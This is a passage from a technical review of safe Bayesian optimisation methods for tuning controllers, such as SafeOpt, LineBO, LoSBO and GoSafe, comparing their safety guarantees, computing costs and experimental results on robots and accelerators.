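| ISE alone | worse on the island, because it ignores the objective |
| GoOSE | failed on the line and the quadcopter |
| ISE-BO | never better; poor on the line and below par on the island |

VTL, a close relative of ITL, minimises the sum of the variances in A instead of the joint entropy. It did slightly better than ITL overall. According to the researchers, this is because a setting joins S when its own interval becomes narrow enough, and VTL reduces the individual variances directly.

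Part of ITL's lead over SafeOpt comes from how the two algorithms certify settings as safe, since SafeOpt used the Lipschitz rule and ITL used the GP bound. The researchers attribute SafeOpt's slow progress on the line and the quadcopter to its cautious Lipschitz expansion. The version of SafeOpt without a Lipschitz constant is a fairer comparison because it has the same safe set as ITL. Its weakness was that its test for expanders looks only one step ahead, whereas ITL's score also counts how much a trial helps with later expansion.

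The same caution applies to another experiment, in which ITL found a third safe region beyond an unsafe gap and SafeOpt did not. The kernel had a built-in repeating pattern, so readings in one region carried information about the others, which the GP bound could use but the Lipschitz rule could not.

The comparison with ISE-BO also comes only from the ITL researchers. The two groups worked in parallel, and the ISE-BO experiments do not include ITL. The ITL researchers chose the two artificial tasks to show where existing methods fall short. Their results make ITL look like the strongest of these rules, but a neutral comparison on a range of machines would be more convincing.

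### A weighted sum instead of a maximum

ISE-BO ranks each setting by the larger of its two scores, so the smaller one doesn't affect the choice. Suppose one certified setting scores 0.37 nats for safety and nothing for the optimum, and another scores 0.25 for each. ISE-BO picks the first, although the second would yield 0.50 nats in total, because a single run of the arm measures both clearance and tracking error. Adding the scores would reverse the choice, but someone would have to set the weights for the sum.

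Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, use a weighted sum in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns a policy, a rule for choosing an action in each state. Their algorithm, SOOPER, starts with a cautious policy from a simulator or from recorded data. Before each action, it adds the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the cost of taking that action and then following the cautious policy. If the total would reach the safety budget, the cautious policy takes over. The agent plans in a learned model of its surroundings, and maximises the expected discounted sum of

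reward + (λ_explore + λ_expand)·(model uncertainty)

The first weight rewards the agent for learning where high returns might be, and the second for learning what would let more policies count as safe. Both multiply the same uncertainty, so only their sum affects what the agent does. Unlike ISE-BO, SOOPER therefore gives the same bonus for visiting an uncertain state whichever aim the visit serves.

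Wendl and colleagues derive formulas for both weights and prove that, with these weights, total regret grows more slowly than the number of episodes for sufficiently smooth models. The formulas can give very large weights. With rewards of at most 1 per step, a discount factor of 0.99, four state variables, β = 2 and a noise level of 0.1, λ_explore is more than 35,000, so reward would have almost no effect on the agent's choices until its model was extremely accurate. The formula for λ_expand also includes the margin by which the best safe policy stays within the budget, which nobody knows beforehand.

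In practice, the user has to choose the weight. Wendl and colleagues varied it on a task in which a cart swings a pole upright while staying within position limits. An intermediate weight gave the lowest regret. With a smaller weight, the agent failed to enlarge its set of safe policies, and with a larger one, it spent too many episodes exploring. The choice mattered less as the number of episodes grew, but an engineer with only 30 trials may not have enough to benefit from this.

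## Making the selection affordable in continuous and many-dimensional spaces

Most of the rules so far choose a trial by going through the safe set one setting at a time. This is quick for the quadrotor's two gains, where Berkenkamp and colleagues needed well under a second per trial on an ordinary laptop, but more parameters make it difficult. With 100 values for each parameter, a grid has 10,000 settings in two dimensions and 10¹² in six, where storing the lower and upper bounds of a single function would take 16 terabytes. The expander test needs even more computation, because if a quarter of the six-dimensional grid is safe, it has to check about 1.9 × 10²³ pairs of settings. At a billion pairs per second, choosing one trial would take six million years.

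A coarser grid does not solve this. *Constrained Bayesian Optimization with Particle Swarms for Safe Adaptive Controller Tuning* (Duivenvoorden, Berkenkamp and colleagues, 2017) points out that settings must be close together for the GP to extend safety from one to the next. Ten values per parameter would cut the six-dimensional grid to a million settings, but on a domain 14 length scales wide, like the quadrotor's, neighbours would be roughly 1.5 length scales apart. Even with β = 2, the arm's first run certifies settings only up to 0.65 length scales away, so the search would never expand beyond its seed.

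### Computing time and trials

A faster program reduces computing time but not the number of trials. After the arm's first run, with β = 5.26, the certified circle has a radius of 0.48 length scales and covers 0.4% of a two-dimensional domain of that width. In six dimensions, a ball of the same radius covers about one part in 120 million. A search that has to map the whole reachable set will therefore need far more trials in six dimensions, and the only way to reduce that number is to leave most of the space unexplored.

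Whether computing time or trial time matters more depends on the machine. In the mobile networks studied in *Collaborative Safe Bayesian Optimization*, one trial often takes a day, so an hour of computing would add little delay. At SwissFEL, a Swiss accelerator that produces X-ray laser pulses, an averaged reading takes 0.4 seconds, so even one second of computing per trial slows the search.

Checking that a candidate is safe takes little computation, however the candidate was found, because one GP prediction for each safety function shows whether the lower bound there is above the threshold. It takes much more computation to show that no other candidate has a wider interval, or that no expander is left. Methods that reduce computation therefore tend to keep the safety guarantee and give up full expansion, convergence or both.

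### Particle swarms

Duivenvoorden and colleagues replaced the grid with particle swarms. A particle is a setting that moves through the space in steps. Its velocity at each step combines its previous velocity with pulls towards the best setting it has found so far and the best setting its swarm has found.

One swarm looks for expanders and another for maximisers. With h = 0 and all values in units of the prior standard deviation, each swarm maximises a score of the form

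I(x)·(σ(x) + p(x))

where p(x) is zero if the lower bound on safety is positive and a growing penalty if it is negative. The factor I(x) differs between the two swarms:

expanders: I(x) = exp(−5·l_g(x)²)

maximisers: I(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(l* − u_f(x)))

Here l* is a third swarm's estimate of the highest lower bound on f in S. The algorithm then tries whichever of the two winners has the larger standard deviation. If the third swarm misses the true highest lower bound, l* is too low and the maximiser swarm gives too much weight to poor settings.

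The smooth factors replace SafeOpt's yes-or-no tests, which would give the particles no slope to climb. The expander score favours uncertain settings with a lower bound near the threshold, because such settings usually lie at the edge of S. It doesn't check whether a trial could certify new settings as safe.

In the seven-point example, with β = 2 and a prior standard deviation of 1, this substitution gives the highest score in both swarms to point 2, which is on neither of SafeOpt's lists. Point 2 scores 0.26 as an expander and 0.15 as a maximiser. Its lower bound of 0.2 makes it look like an edge point, and its upper bound is only 0.05 short of the cut-off for M. The example is unfavourable to the method because the Lipschitz rule determines S. When the GP's lower bound determines S instead, a lower bound near the threshold generally does mean that the edge is close.

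The particles start from a short list of safe settings. A new setting joins the list only if it is safe and far enough from those already on it, so the list grows much more slowly than a grid would.

The algorithm remains safe because it still relies on the GP's lower bounds, but full expansion and convergence are no longer guaranteed, since the swarm may not find the best-scoring setting. The researchers tested the method on a quadrotor flying a circle 3 metres across, tuning first two and then four parameters of an adaptive controller. With 100 values per parameter, a grid over four parameters would have 100 million settings. They report that tuning was reliable and that choosing each trial took drastically less computing time.

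A swarm is a reasonable solver for this job. *Safety-Aware Cascade Controller Tuning Using Constrained Bayesian Optimization* (2020) compares ways of maximising an acquisition function and warns that gradient-based solvers can get trapped at local optima. In that comparison, a coarse grid took less computing time than a swarm but led to worse controller gains.

### Two continuous problems

Zagorowska, König and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient safe learning for controller tuning with experimental validation*, kept SafeOpt's definitions and gave them to a numerical solver as two optimisation problems:

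1. Find the certified setting x with the widest interval, subject to u_f(x) being at least the best guaranteed value.
2. Find a pair of settings, x inside S and x' outside, with the widest interval at x, such that the best plausible reading at x would certify x'.

The second problem is the hypothetical-measurement test in continuous form. It has no solution if no expander exists, and many solvers fail on such problems. The researchers therefore turned its last condition into a penalty. The solver maximises

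w(x) − c·(the amount by which x' would still fall short of the threshold)

where the shortfall is zero if x' would be certified. If the winning pair has no shortfall, x is a true expander, and the algorithm tries it or the maximiser, whichever has the wider interval. Otherwise it tries the maximiser.

The weight c should be neither too small nor too large. Suppose one pair has a width of 2.0 and a shortfall of 0.5, while a true expander has a width of 1.2. With c = 1, the first pair scores 1.5 and ranks above the expander, which scores 1.2. The algorithm then rejects the first pair because of its shortfall and tries the maximiser, even though an expander was available. With c = 2, the first pair's score drops to 1.0 and the expander is selected. If c is very large, the solver mainly reduces the shortfall and may return a narrow interval.

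The solver was a pattern search, which compares points on a small mesh around the current one and refines the mesh as it goes. This method is local, so its result can depend on where it starts. Zagorowska and colleagues sampled settings across the space, paired each safe one with the nearest uncertified one, and started the expander search from one of these pairs.

They argue that using the same definitions preserves SafeOpt's safety. This holds if the program checks the final candidate against the exact threshold, since a solver may accept small violations of its constraints. The convergence proof no longer applies, because a local solver may miss the widest interval in M ∪ G.

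In a simulation with three gains, the method reached a tracking cost of 3.4 in 17 seconds, while the best grid version reached 4.3 in 56 seconds. The researchers then tuned four gains of an industrial motion stage with sub-micrometre precision:

| Method | Trials | Total time | Average position error (scaled) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt on a grid | 50 | 253 min | 136.7 |
| SafeOpt without a grid | 100 | 37 min | 23.3 |
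| GoOSE | 100 | 18 min | 31.7 |
| Built-in automatic tuner | – | 2 min | 52.6 |

They stopped the grid version early because the time needed to choose a single trial had grown to 20 minutes. The grid-free version was about 14 times faster per trial. It still spent most of its 37 minutes computing, mainly searching for expanders, because each measurement lasted only 1.2 seconds.

GoOSE took half as long because it made little use of expanders. Zagorowska and colleagues attribute their own method's lower error to the expanders, which is plausible, but the evidence is weak. They measured each final controller at ten positions on the stage. This shows how consistent each controller is, but not how much the result would vary between tuning runs.

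### One line at a time

Kirschner, Mutný and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive and Safe Bayesian Optimization in High Dimensions via One-Dimensional Subspaces*, made the search space smaller. Their method, LineBO, draws a line through the best setting found so far, optimises along it, then draws another line through the new best setting. Each line can be random, parallel to one parameter's axis, or in the estimated direction of steepest improvement. In the safe version, SafeOpt runs on each line, where a grid of a few hundred points is enough however many dimensions the full space has. All the lines share one GP, so trials on earlier lines can help certify part of the next one as safe.

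Unlike the swarm and the grid-free solver, LineBO is also designed to need fewer trials, because it does not map the whole safe set.

Kirschner and colleagues proved that, without safety constraints, searching along random lines eventually leads to the global optimum. After K lines, the remaining gap shrinks in proportion to (1/K)^(2/(d − 1)), down to the accuracy of the individual line searches, where d counts only the directions in which the objective varies. Ignoring constants, a gap of 0.1 takes about 300 lines for d = 6 and about 3 billion for d = 20. Near an optimum where the objective is shaped like a smooth bowl, the number of trials needed grows only polynomially with the dimension, so LineBO is mainly useful as a local search method in many dimensions.

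With constraints, SafeOpt's guarantee keeps the trials on each line safe, but the search can miss part of the reachable set. Kirschner and colleagues give a U-shaped safe set as a counterexample. Suppose the best setting so far is at one tip of the U and the optimum is at the other, so that the straight line between them leaves the safe set. Going around the bend would take several lines, and each must pass through the best setting so far. If performance is worse along the bend, every line starts again from the first tip. SafeOpt on a full grid would get around the bend by evaluating expanders. A convex safe set avoids the problem because it contains the whole segment between any two of its settings.

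Over 100 repetitions on artificial benchmarks with safety limits, LineBO clearly outperformed SafeOpt in two dimensions and the swarm version in higher dimensions. The results depended strongly on the starting point. As in the GoOSE tests on random functions, the objective was also the safety function, so any setting better than the start was safe. This setup suits a method that moves from one good setting to a better one, and the comparison might change with a separate constraint such as the arm's clearance.

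At SwissFEL, the researchers tuned between 5 and 40 parameters to increase the energy of the laser pulses. The safety constraint was a minimum pulse energy, and the safe version kept to it. After 600 steps, or about 15 minutes, the search had beaten the previous expert setting. The 40-parameter result comes from a single successful run. *Tuning Particle Accelerators with Safety Constraints using Bayesian Optimization* (2022) uses the line method again, partly because it makes each trial much simpler to choose.

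### A cheaper estimator

Even without a grid, the GP's computing time grows with the cube of the number of trials. This is negligible for 30 trials, but it matters for thousands of trials or for a small computer inside a robot. *A computationally lightweight safe learning algorithm* (Baumann, Kowalczyk and colleagues, 2023) replaces the GP with the Nadaraya–Watson estimator, a weighted average of the readings within some distance λ of a setting. Its algorithm, CoLSafe, still uses a Lipschitz constant, builds M and G as SafeOpt does, and tries the setting with the widest interval.

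If the readings near a setting have a total weight κ of at least 1, the true value is within

Lλ + 2σ√(log(√(1 + κ)/δ)/κ)

of the average. The second term comes from noise and shrinks as trials accumulate. The first allows for the change in the function over the distance λ, and it never shrinks. On the arm, with L = 2, λ = 0.2 and δ = 0.05, a first clearance reading of 1.5 certifies gains within 0.37 of the seed, compared with 0.48 for the GP. Repeating the run can never extend this beyond 0.55, although exact knowledge of the clearance would certify gains up to 0.75 away. A smaller λ would help, but then fewer readings would count towards each average.

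Baumann and colleagues prove safety for a finite set of settings, but they don't prove full expansion or convergence. Their proof also bounds the noise for only one setting in one round, whereas a safe run requires all the intervals to hold at once. Dividing δ by the number of settings times the number of trials would close this gap. For 2,500 settings and 410 trials, this correction more than doubles the noise term after a first reading.

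One test of CoLSafe tuned two controller parameters of a simulated seven-joint robot arm over 410 trials. In the last round, SafeOpt took more than an hour to suggest a setting and CoLSafe took 12.5 seconds, but SafeOpt explored a larger safe region. The size of the dataset explains little of that hour, because a laptop can invert a 410 × 410 matrix in well under a second. Most of the hour must come from repeating GP calculations across the grid, or from how the program was written.

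CoLSafe doesn't solve the problem of many dimensions either, because it still uses the grid. The CoLSafe paper cites a scheme that computes the average in time proportional to (log n)^d for n trials and d parameters. With 410 trials and six parameters, that is about 47,000, so adding up the 410 readings directly would probably be faster.

### What newer methods do with the expanders

The 2025 and 2026 methods of Tokmak and colleagues and *Collaborative Safe Bayesian Optimization* all keep an explicit expander set. *Lipschitz Safe Bayesian Optimization for Automotive Control* (2025), which extends LoSBO to several safety functions, also keeps one. None of these methods is mainly intended to handle many dimensions.

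*Safe Bayesian Optimization for the Control of High-Dimensional Embodied Systems* (2024) addresses many-dimensional spaces with a method called HDSafeBO, whose selection step has no separate list of expanders. HDSafeBO compresses the parameters into a space with fewer dimensions and looks for safe settings in a small region of that space. It then uses Thompson sampling, which draws a random function from the GP and tries the safe setting where that function is highest. The drawn function may peak at the edge of the safe set, but the method does not choose trials there in order to expand the set.

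Its safety requirement is also weaker, because it applies to each trial separately. If each trial has a 99% chance of being safe and the trials are independent, the chance that all of 100 trials are safe is 37%.

### When the search misses a narrow expander

Suppose the safe set is roughly a cube, and the only route to better settings leads through a patch on one side, a tenth as wide as that side in every direction. In two dimensions, the side is a line and the patch covers a tenth of it. If a program starts its expander search from 300 random places along that side, about 30 of them fall in the patch. In six dimensions, the side has five dimensions and the patch covers 1/100,000 of it, so the chance that any of the 300 starts falls in the patch is 0.3%. A solver that starts nearby can sometimes reach the patch, but only if the score improves on the way.

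If the program misses the patch, it spends its remaining trials on maximisers and other parts of the edge, and returns the best setting in a safe set that is too small, even though every trial is safe and every interval may be correct. An empty G on a grid means that no expanders are left on that grid, but after an approximate search it may only mean that the solver missed the remaining expanders.

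Zagorowska and colleagues saw how much the starting points matter in their three-gain simulation. They varied the number of settings sampled to find starting pairs, using either a Latin hypercube, which spreads the samples evenly along each axis, or purely random sampling. The table gives the share of the space certified as safe at the end and the final tracking cost (lower is better):

| Settings sampled | Safe share, Latin hypercube | Cost | Safe share, random | Cost |
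|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 31% | 5.7 | 28% | 5.7 |
| 300 | 5% | 5.7 | 76% | 20 |
| 500 | 15% | 5.7 | 35% | 5.7 |
| 700 | 0.3% | 5.7 | 5% | 5.7 |

With 700 evenly spread samples, the nearest uncertified setting was always close by, so the expander search started near the initial safe set and stayed there. The algorithm found an expander in every round but certified only 0.3% of the space. The final cost was no worse, because the good gains happened to be in the area it searched. The run that certified the largest share of the space as safe gave the worst result, because it stopped after two rounds at one of its starting settings.

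The researchers' fixed starting pair, which used a setting known to be unstable, led to a safe share of 28%, but the whole run took 27 seconds instead of about 3. They suggest running the expander search from several starting pairs in parallel. Mixing pairs close to the edge with pairs further away would guard against the clustering seen with 700 samples, but would require more computing before each trial.

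## Checking a run: when to stop and what goes wrong

A run that has missed an expander ends much like a finished run, so the engineer needs a clear stopping test and a way to check the intervals the test depends on.

### When to stop and what to report

The standard test is to stop when

max w(x) over x in M ∪ G ≤ ε

SafeOpt always proposes the setting with the widest interval, so a program only has to check the width at its next choice. Tokmak and colleagues' 2025 algorithm ends the run as soon as that width falls below the tolerance, without trying that setting.

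If the true values have stayed inside all the intervals, S then contains the whole reachable set for accuracy ε. The setting to report is the one in S with the highest lower bound on f, and its value of f is within ε of the reachable optimum. The test does not cover settings outside the reachable set.

Returning the setting with the highest lower bound gives a better guarantee than returning the one with the highest predicted mean. Suppose one pair of gains has a mean of 1.8 and an interval from 1.2 to 2.4, while another has a mean of 1.6 and an interval from 1.5 to 1.7. The first pair's true value could be as low as 1.2, while the second guarantees at least 1.5. Once the stopping test has succeeded, both rules return a setting within ε of the best, so the choice matters mainly when a run stops early.

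Most runs on real machines stop early because the budget runs out, but the engineer can still bound the loss inside S. In the seven-point example, point 3 has a lower bound of 1.5 and no other certified point can exceed 1.8, so the loss from reporting point 3 is at most 0.3. This bound does not cover point 6, which might reach 1.7 or more but lies outside S. A complete report therefore gives the possible loss inside S and says whether any expanders remain.

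### What to log

After each trial, the engineer should record the sizes of S, M and G, whether the chosen setting came from M, G or both, and the width of its interval. In a healthy run, S grows in jumps and then levels off. The choices shift from expanders to potential maximisers, G becomes empty or nearly empty, and M narrows to a small group of good settings.

The width of the confidence interval at the chosen point can jump when the safe set S grows, but SafeOpt's convergence proof shows that it never rises while S stays the same. If it does, the program has a fault or does not intersect each new confidence interval with the earlier ones.

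| What the log shows | Likely causes |
|---|---|
| S stays at the seed and G does not empty | intervals too wide, or a clearance close to the level needed for the next step |
| G empties after a few trials while S is small | intervals too narrow, a coarse grid, missed expanders, or an unsafe gap |
| M hardly shrinks | intervals for f too wide, or many settings that perform almost equally well |
| S loses settings | the program uses only the latest intervals |
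| G equals S until the end | a wrong expander test |

Several causes can produce the same pattern, so recording what the GP predicted before each trial also helps. The predicted standard deviation of a reading is √(σ²(x) + σ²). After the first run, the predicted mean clearance half a unit from the arm's seed is 1.31, and the standard deviation of a reading is 0.49. A reading of 0.1 there would be 2.5 standard deviations below the predicted mean.

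If the model were right, about one reading in 20 would be more than two standard deviations from its prediction. Four or more such readings in 30 trials would happen only about 5% of the time, so they are a good reason to pause. A model that passes this check may still be wrong further out, because the readings all come from certified settings, often close to earlier trials.

Noise can push a safe setting's reading below the threshold. With a noise level of 0.1, a pair of gains with a true clearance of 0.05 gives a negative reading 31% of the time. Fiedler and colleagues point out that such false alarms can trigger a costly emergency stop. For LoSBO, they suggest setting the noise allowance E to twice the largest possible error, so that every newly certified setting has enough margin to keep its readings, as well as its true value, above the threshold.

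### How wrong intervals change the two sets

The seven-point example shows what happens when β is wrong. The table keeps S and the middle of each interval fixed, and multiplies the widths by 0.4 (as when β = 2 replaces β = 5) or by 2:

| Widths | M | G | Next trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 times as wide | {3} | {5} | point 5 |
| as before | {3, 4} | {1, 5} | point 5 |
| twice as wide | {1, 2, 3, 4, 5} | {1, 2, 4, 5} | point 2 |

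With the narrow intervals, point 4 drops out of M because its upper bound (1.56) is below point 3's lower bound (1.62). If the true values are 1.75 at point 4 and 1.55 at point 3, the search has discarded the best certified point and will never return to it.

Narrow intervals can also end expansion too soon. Suppose the true value at point 5 is 1.1, enough to certify point 6. One low reading could push the upper bound at point 5 below 1.0, leaving G empty. The run would then pass the stopping test early, and its log would look like the log of an unusually efficient run.

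The machine is at risk when the lower bounds are too high. The narrow interval at point 5 has a lower bound of 0.63 instead of 0.3, so on a finer grid the Lipschitz rule would certify point 5.5 as safe. If the true value at point 5 is 0.3, the value at point 5.5 could be −0.2.

Intervals that are too wide do not endanger the machine, but they stop M and G from narrowing the choice of points. In the last row of the table, M ∪ G is the whole of S, so the search tries point 2, the most uncertain point, which had been ruled out as useless under the correct intervals. In a longer run, wide intervals also keep the lower bounds low, so S grows slowly or not at all.

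### What happens when β is a rule of thumb

Fiedler and colleagues measured both kinds of failure. They first tested the intervals alone on 100 random functions of one variable, each with norm 10. For each function, they generated 10,000 datasets of 100 noisy readings, fitted a GP with the correct kernel, and checked whether the function stayed inside the intervals with β = 2. On average, the function left the intervals in 2,727 of the 10,000 datasets.

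The standard deviation was 3,882, close to the largest possible for that average. So for most functions the intervals must have either held or failed nearly every time. An engineer cannot tell beforehand which kind of function a machine has. The test was also harsh, because it took readings between 0 and 1 but checked the intervals from −2 to 2. A safe search relies less on predictions so far from its data.

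They then ran SafeOpt itself. On one function, β = 2 led to at least one unsafe trial in 2,862 of 10,000 runs. They argue that tuning β until the failures stop would not solve the problem, because the tuning runs would also have to be safe.

#### Real-β-SafeOpt and LoSBO

The direct repair is Real-β-SafeOpt, which is SafeOpt with β computed from the proven formula after every trial. It needs a Lipschitz constant, a bound on the noise's tails, a kernel whose function space contains the true function, and an upper bound B on that function's norm. With δ = 0.01 and B set to the correct norm of 10, it had no failures in 10,000 runs on the same function, but with B set to 2.5 it failed in 1,338.

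LoSBO's safety guarantee depends only on the Lipschitz constant and the noise allowance E. If both are right, every trial is safe with certainty, not just with high probability. The allowance can vary between settings, which would suit an arm whose readings become erratic near instability. The guarantee doesn't cover noise without a known limit, such as normally distributed noise.

The main comparison used 100 functions, 10,000 runs per function and 20 trials per run. Fiedler and colleagues chose each seed from the same safe stretch as the global maximum, so no unsafe gap stood in the way. Performance is 0% at the safety threshold and 100% at the maximum:

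| Method | Runs that never started | Runs with an unsafe trial | The same, for the worst function | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt with β = 2 | 1.93% | 3.95% | 28.62% | 88.75% |
| Real-β-SafeOpt, norm set to 2.5 | 3.16% | 0.859% | 13.38% | 88.76% |
| Real-β-SafeOpt, norm set to 10 (correct) | 30.40% | none | none | 82.45% |
| Real-β-SafeOpt, norm set to 20 | 68.34% | none | none | 76.69% |
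| LoSBO | 0.018% | none | none | 90.90% |

The safety guarantee should hold for every function, so a low average failure rate is not enough. With the norm set to 2.5, 0.859% of runs had an unsafe trial, below the 1% target, but for the worst function the rate was over 13%. The table also shows that a more cautious setting, twice the correct norm, more than doubled the share of runs that never started.

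LoSBO was best or tied for best on every measure, but the settings for Real-β-SafeOpt exaggerate the gap. Fiedler and colleagues gave the GP a noise variance of 0.01, although no reading was wrong by more than 0.01. With that variance, after one trial at the seed, β is 10.4 and σ(x) is 0.10, so the lower bound is 1.04 below the mean. LoSBO subtracts only 0.02 from the reading. With a GP noise variance of 0.0001, which the formula also allows, β would rise to 15.3 but σ(x) would fall to 0.01. The lower bound would then be only 0.15 below the mean, and far more runs would probably have started.

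LoSBO also ran with a nearly perfect Lipschitz constant, 10% above the steepest slope of the true function. The experiments vary the norm and the kernel but not this constant, so they don't show what happens to LoSBO when its main assumption, the Lipschitz bound, fails.

A wrong length scale can make even Real-β-SafeOpt unsafe. Fiedler and colleagues report that with a GP length scale four times too long, unsafe trials occurred in 12.57% of all runs, and in 943 of 10,000 runs (9.43%) for the worst function. The worst function can't have a lower rate than the average, so one of these figures must be wrong, but both are far above 1%. LoSBO stayed safe because its certificates don't use the kernel.

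### Bounds from simulated noise and simulated functions

Two newer methods keep SafeOpt's selection rule but compute the intervals differently. The 2025 algorithm of Tokmak and colleagues drops the usual assumption about the tails of the noise. The engineer must instead be able to simulate the noise. Before each trial, the program draws a number of noise values and takes the largest in size as a bound b for that trial. It then uses, to a close approximation,

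β = B + √(b₁² + b₂² + … + bₜ²) / √λ

where B is again the norm and λ is the GP's noise variance. At the settings they used, one function needs 71 noise values before the first trial and 171 before the 200th, which takes almost no computing time.

In one example with heavy-tailed noise that grew with the setting, the new algorithm stayed safe but a standard one did not. This comparison does not isolate the effect of the heavy tails, because the standard algorithm assumed a noise level of 0.00001 when the actual noise was up to about 20,000 times larger. On a simulated robot arm, the new algorithm tuned two parameters over 200 trials without violating its constraint.

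The guarantee has a gap because the theorem claims 90% safety for all trials together, but each noise bound may fail with a probability of up to 10% at its own trial. Dividing the 10% among 200 trials would fix this step, but would require about 36,000 noise values before the last trial. The practical risk is probably small, because β depends on the combined size of the errors, and a few large errors rarely outweigh bounds that are mostly looser than necessary.

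This β also undermines the stopping test because it grows roughly as √t. The standard deviation at any setting can fall no faster than 1/√t, so an interval can hardly become narrower than twice the noise bound. In the robot simulation that limit was about 0.05 and the tolerance was 0.001, so the run could never have met its own stopping test. β would have to grow more slowly than √t for the run to stop, but Tokmak and colleagues took growth no faster than √t as evidence that it would.

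#### Sampling whole functions

In 2026, Tokmak and colleagues removed the norm as well. The program generates random functions from a model the engineer chooses, then adjusts each one to fit the readings after subtracting simulated noise from them. At every setting, the interval runs from the lowest of these functions to the highest. The model can include sudden jumps, which matter for machines whose performance collapses when they crash.

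For one function on 1,000 settings, the standard theory required 21,338 random functions. Only a few dozen of them touched the edges of the intervals. A refined version of the theory adjusts the requirement based on that number. In this example it required 674 functions, after 1,877 had been drawn in total.

M keeps its usual definition, but G becomes the certified settings outside M that are closest to some uncertified setting. This takes little compute, but an edge setting counts as an expander even when its clearance is known to be too low for a trial there to certify anything new.

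The algorithm stops when M ∪ G is empty or the budget runs out. M always contains at least one setting while S is not empty, so only the budget can end a normal run. An engineer who wants a stopping test should base it on the width and restore a proper test for expanders.

As with HDSafeBO, the safety guarantee applies to each trial separately. At the paper's settings, the guaranteed probability of safety is 90% per trial, so the chance of getting through 20 independent trials without a failure could be as low as 12%. In the paper's experiment, which tuned two gains of a real rotary pendulum, all 20 trials were safe. The guarantee also assumes that the true function behaves like another random draw from the adjusted model, which the engineer can't check from one machine.

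### Allowing a fixed rate of unsafe trials

Another approach is to set β from the failures observed during the run. *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction* (Zhang, Park and Simeone, 2023) proposes SAFE-BOCP, which does this using online conformal prediction. Online conformal prediction adjusts a model's intervals after each result to keep the error rate near a target. Here an error is an unsafe trial, and the target is for at most a fraction α of the T trials to be unsafe.

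The program keeps a running score e for the excess of unsafe trials:

new e = e + η(error − α₀)

The error is 1 after an unsafe trial and 0 after a safe one. The engineer chooses the step size η, and α₀ is a slightly stricter target calculated from α, η and T. The program then sets β so that a standard normal variable lies between −β and β with probability e. If e is 1 or more, β is infinite and only the seeds remain in S. If e is 0 or less, β is zero.

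Suppose the arm has 30 trials, α = 0.1 and η = 2, and the search starts with e = 0.95, which gives β = 1.96. Each safe trial lowers e by 0.14. After seven safe trials β is zero, and the program certifies as safe every setting whose predicted clearance is at least the threshold, however uncertain the prediction. An unsafe trial then raises e by 1.86 and sends the search back to the seed for seven trials. The method therefore tends to use up its allowance of failures.

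If the safety readings are exact, this rule needs no assumptions about the safety function, but it can't guarantee zero failures. The theorem is stated for any positive α, but αT must be at least 1, where T is the number of trials. With 30 trials and α = 0.03, αT is 0.9, so the theorem would allow no unsafe trials, even though the first trial might be unsafe.

When readings are noisy, an unsafe setting can give a good reading, so SAFE-BOCP raises the threshold and counts every reading below it as an error. For 30 trials with a noise level of 0.1 and 90% reliability, the arm's threshold would rise from 0 to 0.27. A seed that is safe by only a small margin would produce many false errors, and the search could spend most of its trials at that seed.

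Zhang and colleagues compared SAFE-BOCP with SafeOpt on artificial functions of one variable. With the correct kernel and norm, SafeOpt made no unsafe trials and reached about 83% of the best value in 20 trials. SAFE-BOCP, allowed 10% unsafe trials, reached 84.5%. When the length scale was three times too long, SafeOpt made many unsafe trials, while SAFE-BOCP kept to its permitted rate. Allowing some unsafe trials therefore improved the result only slightly when the model was correct, and was useful mainly as protection against an incorrect model.

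#### Safety relative to standard treatment

Sometimes "safe" means no worse than current practice. In *Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies*, Avery, da Silva and Jensen (2026) consider a trial of a new drug for high blood pressure. Each patient should do at least about as well as under the standard treatment, but nobody observes how a patient on the new drug would have done under it.

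Their method estimates this from earlier patients. It uses part of the old data to fit a prediction, and the rest to find how far outcomes tend to exceed that prediction. This gives an upper bound that the missing outcome stays below with a chosen probability. The safety function is

outcome on the new drug − upper bound for the standard treatment + tolerance

Suppose the standard treatment is predicted to lower a patient's blood pressure by 10 points, with an upper bound of 14, and the tolerance is 5. A reduction of 11 on the new drug gives a safety value of 11 − (14 − 5) = 2. A reduction of 8 gives −1 and counts as a violation, although it is only 2 points short of the prediction. The method then adjusts β as SAFE-BOCP does, but with a slightly lower target to allow for violations that the estimate misses.

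The old data must resemble the new patients, so if the data come from a hospital with younger patients, the method gives more weight to the older patients in the data. Avery and colleagues report that the method met its safety target on a simulated chemical reaction and on film ratings. Neither test is a clinical trial, where unrecorded differences between patients could bias the estimate.

In both methods, safety is a limit on how often trials fail, not on how badly they fail, and several trials can fail in a row. A target failure rate of 10% over 30 trials permits three unsafe runs. That might be tolerable when a failure is a poor film recommendation, but with a robot arm it could mean breaking up to three arms.

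### When a gap stops the search

A search can also finish early even when every interval is correct, as happens at the unstable band between the arm's two stable regions. As the search measures the settings next to the band, their upper bounds approach the safety threshold and the settings drop out of G. No certified setting can be used to certify one on the other side of the band. If the band is three length scales wide, trials on one side give almost no information about the other.

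The search then compares its potential maximisers, passes the stopping test and reports the reachable optimum. The log shows no sign of a problem. More trials, a better β or a finer grid would not help, because the theorem does not guarantee that the search will cross the band.

Adding a second seed on the far side solves the problem. S then starts as two separate regions, and SafeOpt chooses from both under the same rules. But the engineer has to know a safe setting there before the search, and often doesn't know whether a second region exists.

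#### Starting a trial outside the safe set

GoSafe, which Baumann and colleagues proposed in 2021, adds a third kind of trial to those at potential maximisers and expanders. The robot starts a run with a setting not certified as safe, and a controller known to be safe can take over during the run. Fiedler and colleagues cite GoSafe as a way to build the machine's dynamics into the safety mechanism.

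The method relies on the fact that a controller rarely breaks a machine instantly. On the arm, the danger builds up over several swings, and the program can watch the arm's position and speed throughout. The search proceeds roughly as follows:

1. Explore from the seed in the usual way, and learn from which positions and speeds a certified controller can bring the arm back safely.
2. When ordinary expansion has finished, start a run with gains outside S.
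3. If the arm approaches a state from which recovery is no longer assured, switch to the backup controller and mark the gains as failed.
4. If the run ends without a switch, add the gains to S and expand from there as from a new seed.

A successful trial of this kind can land beyond the unstable band without certifying any gains inside it. The earlier impossibility argument doesn't apply, because it assumed that a trial gives one reading at the end and that nobody can interrupt it.

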